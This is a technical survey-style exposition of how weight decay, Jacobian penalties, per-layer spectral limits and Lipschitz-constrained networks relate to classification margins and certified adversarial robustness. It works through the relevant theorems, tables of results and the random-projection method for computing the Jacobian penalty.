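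In the version of K-FAC used for the table, G approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, the average of J_θᵀJ_θ over the data. J_θ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, so it is a different matrix from J. If G were exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix, the penalty θᵀGθ would be the average squared length of J_θ θ.

In a ReLU network with N layers of weights and no offsets, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies all the logits by the same number. Therefore J_θθ equals N times the vector of logits, so the penalty is N² times the average squared length of that vector. For a linear network, K-FAC's approximation changes the factor from N² to N.

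The theorem of Zhang and colleagues adds one more assumption, that the inputs are whitened, meaning that each component has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with the others. A linear network without offsets computes f(x) = Jx, with the same J everywhere, and therefore

$$\theta^\top G_{\text{K-FAC}}\,\theta = N\cdot\text{average of }\|Jx\|^2 = N\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

Under these conditions, weight decay with K-FAC amounts to a Jacobian penalty. Real images are far from white, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and useful networks are not linear. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested nonlinear networks trained to 100% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the K-FAC norm and the squared Jacobian norm were still highly correlated.

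These results do not show that weight decay widened the margins. In the derivation, the penalised quantity is the average squared size of the logits, which can be reduced by scaling the logits down without moving any decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues do not report logit gaps alongside their Jacobian norms, so some of the 33-fold reduction may be due to this scaling.

They also found that weight decay has a separate effect when networks with batch normalisation are trained using K-FAC. In practice, K-FAC adds a constant to the diagonal of its matrix before inverting it. If the weights grow large, this constant dominates, and K-FAC starts to behave like ordinary gradient descent. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small, which again does not involve penalising the Jacobian.

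### Margins relative to the weight norm

In linear classifiers, the smallest weights for a given gap also give the largest input margin, so a weight penalty is a good substitute for a Jacobian penalty. Several proofs since 2022 have shown that two-layer ReLU networks with the smallest weights for a given gap can instead have small input margins.

The networks in these proofs have a single output f(x), whose sign gives the predicted class, so y·f(x) plays the role of the logit gap. Multiplying all the weights and offsets by a positive number α multiplies the output by α². One can therefore compare networks of different scales by taking the smallest gap over the training set and dividing it by ‖θ‖², where θ now includes the offsets. This ratio is the normalised margin. As *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes, maximising it is equivalent to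 solving

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

which is the support vector machine's problem with all the network's weights in place of w.

Ordinary training moves towards solutions of this problem even without a weight penalty. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved this for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Once the average loss falls below 1/n for n training points, the weights grow without limit and their direction converges to a stationary point of the problem. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum (the KKT conditions) but may not be a minimum.

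At such a point the weights satisfy

$$\theta = \sum_i \mu_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i), \qquad \mu_i \ge 0,$$

where μ_i is zero unless the gap at x_i is exactly 1. Setting the gradient of an L2-penalised loss to zero gives an equation of the same form, except that every μ_i is positive and the gaps can differ. The theorems below are therefore relevant to weight decay, but they do not strictly cover it.

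### A network with smaller weights and a smaller margin

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example that is easy to work through in 100 dimensions. Each training point i, from 1 to 100, lies at distance 10 from the origin along axis i. The first 50 points are positive and the rest are negative. Two networks each have one unit per point and output the sum of the first 50 units minus the sum of the others. Unit j computes relu(0.2x_j − 1) in one network and relu(0.1x_j) in the other. Both networks output exactly 1 at every positive point and −1 at every negative one.

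With the offsets, unit j stays off until x_j exceeds 5, so a small perturbation affects only the one unit that is already on. Without them, all the other units sit exactly at their thresholds. Raising each of the 50 coordinates that belong to the negative class by 0.4 turns on 50 units at once and takes a positive point's score from 1 to −1. The perturbation has a length of only 2.8. The shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero is shorter still:

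| | With offsets | Without offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights and offsets | 204 | 101 |
| Distance from a training point to a score of zero | 5 | 1.4 |
| Squared length of the gradient, with slightly noisy inputs | 0.04 | about 0.5 |

The network without offsets has a larger normalised margin but a much smaller input margin. Rescaling its units as in the a·relu(wx) example would lower its total further, to 20, while the other network's would stay at about 204. If we left the offsets out of the total and rescaled both networks to minimise it, the totals would still be 20 for the network without offsets and 40 for the other.

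A Jacobian penalty favours the more robust network only if the inputs are slightly noisy. At the exact training points, the inactive units of the network without offsets are exactly at their kinks, where software usually sets the derivative to zero. The computed gradient would then have a length of 0.1, against 0.2 for the more robust network, so the Jacobian penalty would also favour the less robust network. With a little noise in every coordinate, about half of these units become active. The gradient's length then rises to about 0.7, and the penalty favours the more robust network by a factor of about twelve.

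Vardi and colleagues prove that the problem is not confined to this example. Their theorem assumes m training points at distance √d from the origin in d dimensions, with at least a fraction c of them in each class. If p is the largest inner product between two different points, ignoring sign, they require

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}.$$

So the points have to be nearly at right angles to each other, and there can be at most about d/3 of them, fewer than in the example. Under these conditions, for every two-layer ReLU network at a stationary point of the problem, whatever its width, a single vector z can reverse the prediction at every training point. The length of z is at most of order √(d/(c²m)). Subtracting z brings every positive point's score to −1 or lower, and adding it brings every negative point's score to 1 or higher.

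Yet much more robust networks exist. If no inner product between two different data points exceeds c′d, for some constant c′ below 1, a network with one unit per point withstands every perturbation of size up to (1 − c′)√d/4. When the points are nearly perpendicular and their number grows in proportion to d, the perturbation needed to fool the stationary networks stays bounded, whereas the largest perturbation a network can be built to withstand grows like √d.

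In experiments with up to d^1.5 random points, far more than the theorem allows, a perturbation in the predicted direction still reversed the network's prediction at every point whose gap was within 10% of the smallest. These points made up at least 92% of the data. Widths from 100 to 8,000 units gave almost the same result. However, Vardi and colleagues had to train until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, well beyond normal practice.

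### Clustered data

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues concerns perturbations of training points and needs fewer points than dimensions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters. Each cluster has one label and a centre μ at distance √d from the origin, and its points scatter around the centre with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. The clusters must satisfy

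$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j| + 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1\Big) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1}{10},$$

which limits both their number and the overlap between their directions. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² points, and there is an upper limit that grows faster than any power of d.

With high probability, every two-layer ReLU network at a stationary point then classifies almost all new points correctly. If each class has at least a fraction c of the k clusters, adding a single vector of length order √(d/(c²k)) also reverses the prediction at almost all new points. A network with one unit per cluster would be just as accurate and would withstand perturbations of length up to √d/8. With about 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the vector's length is about 10, while the network with one unit per cluster withstands perturbations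 of length about 100.

The linear case helps explain the result. Suppose the centres are exactly perpendicular and each class has half of them. The support vector machine's weight vector for the centres is the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, all divided by d. Its length is √(k/d), so the margin is √(d/k), and no linear classifier can do better. A nonlinear network could achieve a margin of order √d by responding to only one cluster's direction near each point. Frei and colleagues show that the stationary networks, although nonlinear, are sensitive to the directions of all k clusters, much like the linear classifier. Small weights therefore give roughly the best linear margin in a problem where a nonlinear network could do about √k times better.

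### How long training takes

These theorems describe the limit that the weights approach after infinitely long training, and real training may stop long before the weights get close to it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two ReLU units with two training points, at −1 and 1. In this case the normalised margin and the input margin agree, because the limiting network's decision boundary is at zero, as far as possible from both points.

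Gradient descent reaches this limit, but extremely slowly. For almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, and any fixed step size up to 0.5, the shortfall in the input margin after t steps is proportional to 1/ln t. Halving the shortfall therefore takes roughly t² steps in total. The boundary's distance from zero is a ratio. Its numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, and its denominator grows like ln t. In simulations with a standard random initialisation, the constant was at least 1 in about a tenth of the successful runs. The denominator in those runs would have to reach about 100 to bring the margin within 0.01 of its best value.

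Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, showed that the weakness on clustered data does not require infinite training. They studied gradient descent from small random weights, with perpendicular cluster centres and a fixed second layer. After a number of steps of order one over the learning rate, each unit's incoming weights are close to a multiple of the average of its class's cluster centres, and they stay that way for a very long time. The network classifies clean data almost perfectly, but its robust accuracy against perturbations of order √(d/k) is almost zero.

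The proof requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, a condition most real data doesn't meet. Li and colleagues still saw the same averaging in an experiment with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, which is well outside that range.

### Changing the labels or the activation

Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent avoids this averaging and learns the clusters separately if each training point is labelled with its cluster instead of its class. Adding up the resulting probabilities for each class gives a two-class network that withstands perturbations of order √d. They then tested this by training ResNet18 to tell odd from even MNIST digits and one half of the CIFAR-10 classes from the other. On both datasets, networks trained with all ten labels were more robust to PGD than those trained with two.

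Min and Vidal changed the activation function instead. Their data has K clusters, whose centres are perpendicular to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. A network that averages the clusters fails at a perturbation of about 1/√K, while one that learns them separately withstands perturbations up to about √2/2, half the distance between two centres. With 20 clusters, these thresholds are about 0.22 and 0.71.

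The polynomial ReLU raises the ordinary ReLU's output to the power p, then divides it by the length of the unit's weight vector raised to the power p − 1. For inputs of length 1, this equals multiplying the ordinary output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight vector. A unit whose weight vector points towards the average of many clusters makes a wide angle with each one, so it responds weakly. Training therefore tends to align each unit with a single cluster.

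Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that gradient flow finds a nearly optimal robust classifier for such data when p is greater than 2 and the clusters are tight enough. The proof assumes equal numbers of training points per cluster, small and balanced starting weights, and a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. In their experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a polynomial ReLU network with p = 3 came close to the optimum, but an ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and a linear classifier did not.

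Multiplying all the weights of a polynomial ReLU network by α multiplies its output by α², as in an ordinary two-layer ReLU network. The normalised margin therefore has the same formula in both networks. But the same weight norm corresponds to different functions in each, so how well small weights substitute for large input margins depends on the architecture.

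## Can limits on each layer's weights guarantee a margin?

Limits on each layer's weights can guarantee a wide margin in a nonlinear network, although a small total weight norm does not. Together, the per-layer limits bound the Jacobian at every input, whereas a Jacobian penalty acts only at the training inputs. However, this bound can be very loose.

### From the chain rule to a product of norms

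In a ReLU network with N layers of weights, the chain rule gives

$$J(x) = W_N\,D_{N-1}(x)\,W_{N-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1,$$

where W_l is the weight matrix of layer l. D_l(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in that layer that is active at x and a 0 for each inactive one. The D matrices never lengthen a vector, and a product of matrices cannot stretch a vector by more than the product of their separate spectral norms. It follows, as Sokolić and colleagues show, that

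$$\|J(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^N \|W_l\|_2 \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^N \|W_l\|_F .$$

Neither product depends on x, so each is a Lipschitz constant for the whole input space.

The Frobenius product can be far larger than the spectral product. For example, suppose a network has three layers, and each is a 100-by-100 orthonormal matrix (one whose rows have length one and are at right angles to each other). Each layer has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of √100 = 10, so the spectral product is 1 and the Frobenius product is 1,000. For a logit gap of 3, the spectral product guarantees a margin of 2.1, while the Frobenius product guarantees only 0.0021.

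The spectral product can be loose too, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged. ReLUs add to the looseness. In the network relu(x) − relu(−x), both layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2, but the true slope is 1 because the two units are never active together.

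Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose their product bound was for a small image classifier. Without regularisation, the bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find. When they included the bound in the training loss, the ratio fell to 1.4. The bound is therefore much more useful for a network trained with it.

### Ways to limit the product

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) adds to the loss a constant times the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms. This penalty shrinks each weight matrix only in the direction that the matrix stretches most, whereas weight decay shrinks it in all directions. Yoshida and Miyato find that direction by power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn until the vector's direction stops changing. Because the weights change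 little between training steps, one iteration per step is enough if it starts from the previous step's vector.

Yoshida and Miyato wanted better accuracy on new data and did not test adversarial attacks. With batches of 64 images, their spectral penalty gave higher accuracy than weight decay in two of four tests and lower accuracy in the other two. With batches of 4,096, it gave higher accuracy in all four, for example 69.7% compared with 67.1% on CIFAR-100. The penalty discourages large norms but sets no limit on them, so it guarantees no particular Lipschitz constant. For convolutional layers, they also penalise the norm of the weights reshaped into a matrix, which can be smaller than the layer's true spectral norm.

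Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, aim for a fixed value instead. They keep the rows of each hidden layer's weight matrix nearly orthonormal, so that its spectral norm stays close to 1. After each ordinary update they apply a correction,

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\,WW^\top W,$$

which moves every stretching factor s of the matrix to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.5, a factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one correction and 0.995 after two. Where a network adds the outputs of several branches, they use a weighted average, since a sum could exceed the limit.

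They show that if the whole network has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size ε can raise the average cross-entropy by at most √2·Lε, or 0.14 when L = 1 and ε = 0.1. But they correct the weight matrices only once per update, and *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that this leaves the matrices only close to orthonormal, so the limit of 1 on the Lipschitz constant is approximate. The final layer is restrained only by weight decay.

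Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues' method for guaranteeing a radius, estimates L from the layers at each training step and adjusts the required logit gap to match. It puts no fixed limit on any layer. The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each batch. After training, one careful calculation of L gives a guaranteed radius for any input.

The method also counts the scaling that batch normalisation applies. Spectral regularisation and Parseval networks limit only the weights, and batch normalisation can undo that limit by rescaling the layer's output. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the methods on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using a 16-layer network with batch normalisation and the Carlini-Wagner attack:

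| Training method | Clean accuracy | Perturbation 0.2 | Perturbation 0.5 | Perturbation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

Parseval training and the spectral penalty did no better than weight decay overall. Lipschitz-margin training did much better, but it differed from the others in both enlarging the gap and including batch normalisation, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. These results came from testing against one attack. The guarantees were far weaker, with a median guaranteed radius of only a little over 0.029.

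Most recent work builds networks whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the whole network does too. One way is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthonormal, as the weights. For a 2-by-2 matrix, this is a rotation whose angle depends on θ. Another way is to start with orthonormal weights and choose updates that keep them orthonormal. Apart from rounding errors, both methods guarantee the constant throughout training, whereas a penalty only encourages it.

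### A certified radius at every input

The margin bound derived earlier needs the largest Jacobian in a ball around the input. A Lipschitz constant L for the whole input space covers every such ball at once, so the prediction at x cannot change within a distance of

$$\frac{g(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where g(x) is the gap between the highest logit and the next. This is the certified radius. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5 it is 0.35, whether or not x was in the training set, and computing it takes one ordinary run of the network.

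*Lipschitz Thinking* illustrates the difference with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 of the image. For a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the certified radius at the same image was about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

A Jacobian penalty cannot supply such a certificate, because it does not limit J away from the training inputs. In the kinked example from earlier, the gap at the training point is 3 and the steepest slope anywhere is 30, so a global constant certifies a distance of 3/30 = 0.1. This certificate is correct, but it is about six times smaller than the actual distance to the boundary, which is about 0.6.

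The product of layer norms still gives a valid certificate for a network trained with a Jacobian penalty, but the certified radius might be tiny. The two layers that stretch and shrink in turn have a combined Jacobian of norm 1, which satisfies the penalty as well as an orthonormal pair would, but the product of their norms is 100, so the certified radius is 100 times too small. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' small classifier, the median certified radius was 0.012 without regularisation and 1.02 with Lipschitz-margin training.

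A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes how Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the published code for one method. The code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than the certificates allowed. Power iteration carries a similar risk because it approaches the spectral norm from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius too large. Other algorithms avoid this error by approaching the norm from above.

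### The best certificates and their cost

The best results so far for deterministic certificates come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Their networks contain no convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with orthonormal matrices, shifts some channels by one position so that neighbouring parts of the image interact, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The table gives certified accuracy for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

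| Test set and network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million weights, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion weights, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion weights, trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

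These perturbations are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 levels. A perturbation of size 36/255 can change one value by 36 levels, or every value by about two thirds of a level.

The biggest advance was on ImageNet at radius 1, where an earlier network of this type had reached 14.2%. At 36/255 the previous best was 40.7%, from a network that had used generated images as well. Randomised smoothing, a rival method, takes a vote over a classifier's predictions for many noisy copies of the input. It works with any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and Hu and colleagues note that certifying one image takes thousands of runs of the network.

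Clean accuracy falls sharply on ImageNet. The network trained for the smaller radius reached 57%, against the 78% that Elsayed and colleagues reported for an ordinary network in 2018. Training for radius 1 lowered clean accuracy by another 16 points. On CIFAR-10, a 2022 network called AOL reached 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255 without generated images, more than the 43.3% in the table, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

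Part of this trade-off depends on the temperature t in the loss. Suppose training divides the logits by t before computing the cross-entropy, then multiplies the result by t. With two classes and t = 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.45 for a correctly classified point with a gap of 0.2, and 0.55 for a misclassified point with a gap of −0.2. Training therefore puts almost as much emphasis on widening correct gaps as on fixing errors. With t = 0.05, the gradient sizes are 0.02 and 0.98, so training concentrates on the errors. A high temperature therefore favours large certified radii, and a low one favours clean accuracy. Conventions differ, and in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a high temperature maximises accuracy.

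### A limit on expression or on training?

A classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have decision cells of any shape, as in the earlier example that scores each input by its distance to the boundary. In principle, then, a constrained network could match the clean accuracy of an ordinary one, but practical layers may not be able to build such functions.

Plain ReLU networks cannot represent every function that a limit on each layer's spectral norm allows. The absolute value |x| equals relu(x) + relu(−x), but each of the two layers then has a spectral norm of √2. Scaling both norms down to 1 leaves |x|/2, which has half the slope that the limit allows. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that no ReLU network with this constraint can represent |x| at its full slope. They proposed an activation that sorts its inputs in small groups, and proved that networks using it can approximate any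 function that respects the limit. Their proof is for distance measured by the largest change to any coordinate, and according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, it does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance.

ReLU does work if a layer also passes its input forward. For example, the layer x − 2·relu(x) computes −|x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. In 2025 Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that networks of this general kind can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, nobody has proved the same for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier with ten logits.

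Training results also suggest that what a constrained network can express is not the only limit on its performance. Hu and colleagues found that larger CIFAR-10 networks improved in clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images to the training of the 256-million-weight network raised its clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2% and its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Both runs used the same constraint, so the first run's results were not the limit of what the network could express. Gains from data can require much more of it, however. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

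In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making the network four times wider raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The approximation theorems do not specify how large a network has to be, and a constrained network may need many more weights than an ordinary one to compute a similar function. The constraint also excludes standard attention, the central component of transformers, because its output can change arbitrarily fast when its inputs are large. The theoretical objection to Lipschitz constraints has weakened a good deal, but no one has yet trained a constrained ImageNet classifier that comes close to ordinary clean accuracy.

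### Penalising each layer's Jacobian

A layer-wise Jacobian penalty lies between a weight penalty and a penalty on the full J. For layer l, let z_i be the input to unit i's activation function φ, and let W_i be the row of weights leading into that unit. The layer's own Jacobian has the squared Frobenius norm

$$\sum_i \varphi'(z_i)^2\,\|W_i\|^2 .$$

The layer-wise penalty is weight decay in which each row's penalty is multiplied by the squared slope of its unit's activation function at the current input. It takes little more computation than an ordinary run of the network, but Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that it does not guarantee the best solution to penalising the full Jacobian.

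Yoshida and Miyato left the penalty out of their experiments because, without the activation functions, it is just weight decay. Their objection is largely right for ReLU networks, where the slope is always 0 or 1, so the penalty is weight decay on the rows of the active units. It also shares weight decay's main weakness: rescaling a unit's weights can change the penalty without changing the function.

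The layer-wise penalty also does not account for whether units reinforce each other. In the earlier comparison, relu(x) + relu(x) and relu(x) − relu(−x) both have an average layer-wise penalty of 3, but the full Jacobian penalty is lower for the second.

The penalty limits J at the training inputs. If R is the average of the N layers' squared norms at x, then the spectral norm of J(x) is at most R^(N/2). In the earlier example a·relu(wx), the slope is 1 for both settings, but this bound is about 50 for (10, 0.1) and 1 for (1, 1). Away from the training inputs, the slopes φ′ can change, so the penalty does not guarantee a margin.

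Gu and Rigazio's penalty protected against attacks only slightly better than random noise did. In a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, an attack needed an average distortion of 0.102 with the penalty, 0.099 with noise added to every layer during training, and 0.087 with neither. Both methods gave a 2.0% error on clean images.

Sokolić and colleagues designed a version that accounts for more of the network. For each layer, they penalise the derivative of one randomly chosen network output with respect to that layer's input. This includes the effect of all the later layers but treats the earlier ones as fixed.

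*DREG*, from June 2026, returns to the simpler form. Its penalty is the expression above, summed over the units and averaged over the layers. Apart from squaring and weighting, this is Gu and Rigazio's penalty, although the paper does not cite them. The paper's main contribution is an experiment with 960 training runs, which combine four activation functions, six regularisers, eight datasets and five random seeds. The datasets include images, text, tables and heart recordings, some with added noise or wrong labels. All the networks were small, with two or three hidden layers.

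| Regulariser | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| DREG | 76.70% |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 76.55% |
| Spectral normalisation | 76.43% |
| Weight decay | 76.37% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 76.36% |
| None | 76.27% |

DREG's gains over weight decay, the loss-gradient penalty and no regularisation were statistically significant, but those over dropout and spectral normalisation were not. Its largest lead over the average of the other methods was 1.29 points, on an MNIST task with 3,500 training images and 40% of the labels corrupted. On three of the four largest or hardest-to-improve datasets, the difference was below 0.1 points. On the noisy datasets as a group, spectral normalisation beat DREG by 75.30% to 75.19%.

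The experiment is reasonable evidence that a layer-wise penalty can slightly improve the accuracy of small networks, especially when data is scarce. It did not include adversarial attacks or measure margins. It also did not test the full Jacobian penalty, so it cannot show how much worse a network performs when the penalty treats its layers separately.

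## How is the Jacobian penalty computed during training?

The full Jacobian penalty takes more computation than a layer-wise one. Hoffman and colleagues define it as λ/2 times the batch average of the squared Frobenius norm of J, and add it to a training loss that may already include other penalties, such as an L2 penalty on the weights. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, they usually set λ to 0.01.

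### Differentiating a derivative

Training software finds the gradient of an ordinary loss by backpropagation. It runs the network forwards, records every operation, and then applies the chain rule backwards from the loss to the weights. One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single number with respect to everything it depends on.

The Jacobian penalty contains derivatives, so computing its gradient takes two stages. The software first backpropagates from the outputs to the input to get the Jacobian J, recording the operations so that it can differentiate through them. It then backpropagates from the penalty to the weights. This method is Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation.

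A single unit, a·relu(wx), illustrates both stages. With w = 2, a = 3 and a positive input, the first stage computes the slope J = aw = 6, so the penalty is (λ/2)(aw)² = 18λ. The second stage differentiates the penalty, which gives λa²w = 18λ for w and λaw² = 12λ for a. Both derivatives are positive, so a gradient descent step on the penalty shrinks both weights.

The penalty gives no gradient to the offsets in a ReLU network, as Varga and colleagues point out, because a small change in an offset does not alter the network's slope. The penalty also jumps whenever a change in the weights switches a unit on or off, which breaks the usual assumption that the training objective is continuous. Varga and colleagues saw no training problems from this, and suggest that a single update rarely switches many units.

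### One backward pass per class

Row c of the Jacobian J is the gradient of logit c with respect to the input. A backward pass computes the gradient of a single number, so the exact penalty for a classifier with C classes takes C backward passes, which is 10 for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet.

A random mixture of the logits avoids this. Let v be a vector of length one with C entries, drawn so that every direction is equally likely. The weighted sum v·z of the logits is a single number, so one backward pass gives its gradient, vJ. Writing J_c for row c, the squared length of this gradient is

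$$\|vJ\|^2 = \sum_{c,k} v_c v_k\, J_c\cdot J_k .$$

Flipping the sign of one entry of v gives an equally likely vector, so v_c v_k averages to zero whenever c and k differ. The squares v_c² add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be 1/C. Only the terms with c = k survive the averaging, and therefore

$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|vJ\|^2 .$$

In the two-input classifier, the rows of J are (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2), and the squared Frobenius norm is 12.5. If v is (1, 0), the estimate C‖vJ‖² is also 12.5. If both entries of v are 0.71, the rows cancel and the estimate is 0. If the entries are 0.71 and −0.71, the rows reinforce each other and the estimate is 25. The average estimate over all directions of v is 12.5.

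### The algorithm

Hoffman and colleagues turn this identity into a short procedure for each batch:

1. For every example, draw C independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length. This makes all directions equally likely.
2. Take the dot product of each example's logits with its random vector, and add up the results over the batch to get one number.
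3. Differentiate that number with respect to the inputs. Each example's logits depend only on its own input, so a single backward pass gives vJ for every example at once.
4. Square the length of each vJ, multiply by C and average over the batch. To use several random vectors per example, repeat the first three steps and average again.
5. Differentiate the result with respect to the weights, multiply by λ/2 and add it to the gradient of the rest of the loss.

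The third step is not quite right for a network with batch normalisation, because each image's logits also depend on the rest of the batch. The gradient for one image then includes its effect on the other images' logits, which the procedure also penalises.

The paper's Equation 8, which gives the estimate for a finite number of random vectors, omits the factor C. The factor appears in Equation 7, the identity Equation 8 comes from, and in the algorithm, so implementations should follow the algorithm. Without the factor, the same λ would give a penalty 10 times too weak on MNIST and 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet.

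Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that Varga and colleagues had published the method two years earlier. The proof by Varga and colleagues covers any random vector whose entries are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance one. They mostly used normal entries without rescaling the vector to a fixed length, and saw no difference in results when they did rescale. They also tried picking one class at random, which gave slightly lower accuracy. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* traces this family of estimators to Hutchinson's work of 1989 and recommends entries of +1 or −1 because they give the smallest variance.

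That recommendation needs a qualification. Hutchinson's result compares vectors with independent entries, and the entries of a vector of fixed length are not independent. For the two-input classifier, with each method scaled to give the right average, the estimates of 12.5 behave as follows:

| Random vector | Possible estimates | Standard deviation divided by mean |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal entries | 0 upwards | 1.41 |
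| Independent random signs | 0 or 25 | 1 |
| Uniform on the unit circle | 0 to 25 | 0.71 |
| One class at random | 12.5 | 0 |

Picking a class at random works perfectly here only because both rows have the same length. It would work poorly if one class's row were much longer than the others.

The random vector v can also multiply the Jacobian from the input side, with one entry per input component. The product Jv measures how fast the logits change as the input moves along v, and the average of ‖Jv‖² is again the squared Frobenius norm if the entries of v are uncorrelated with variance one. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) uses this version for networks that model physical systems.

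### How large the sampling error is

Hoffman and colleagues calculated the variance of their estimate for one example and one random vector. Divided by the square of the mean, it is

$$\frac{2C}{C+2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(JJ^\top JJ^\top)}{\|J\|_F^4} - \frac{2}{C+2} \;\le\; \frac{2(C-1)}{C+2}.$$

The trace Tr(JJᵀJJᵀ) is the sum of the fourth powers of J's stretching factors. If all the rows of J are parallel, there is only one factor, the fraction containing the trace equals 1, and the variance reaches the bound. If the rows are at right angles and equally long, the fraction equals 1/C and the variance is zero, so any single vector gives the exact answer.

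With 10 classes the bound is 2 × 9/12 = 1.5, so the standard deviation is at most √1.5, or about 1.2 times the true value. An estimate for a single image can therefore be badly wrong. In a batch of 100 images with similar Jacobians, each with its own random vector, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is at most about 0.12 times the true value. More classes make little difference because the bound never exceeds 2. With 1,000 classes and the batches of 256 that Hoffman and colleagues used for ImageNet, the standard deviation is at most about 0.09 times the true value.

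The errors cancel less if a few images have much larger Jacobians than the rest. Cancellation also requires a separate random vector for each image. The code that Varga and colleagues printed draws one vector for the whole batch, so if all the images had the same Jacobian, a larger batch would not reduce the error.

The worst case, in which the rows of J are parallel, may be common. Walker and colleagues studied networks flexible enough to change the loss on each training example independently. They proved that, for a given limit on the size of J and the offsets, the loss is lowest when every row of J is a multiple of the input.

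Even so, a noisy estimate does little harm in training. The variance formula describes the penalty's value. Training uses the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights, and the estimate of that gradient is also correct on average. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026), which uses one random vector per step in a model of physical dynamics, argues that the optimiser smooths out the noise over thousands of steps.

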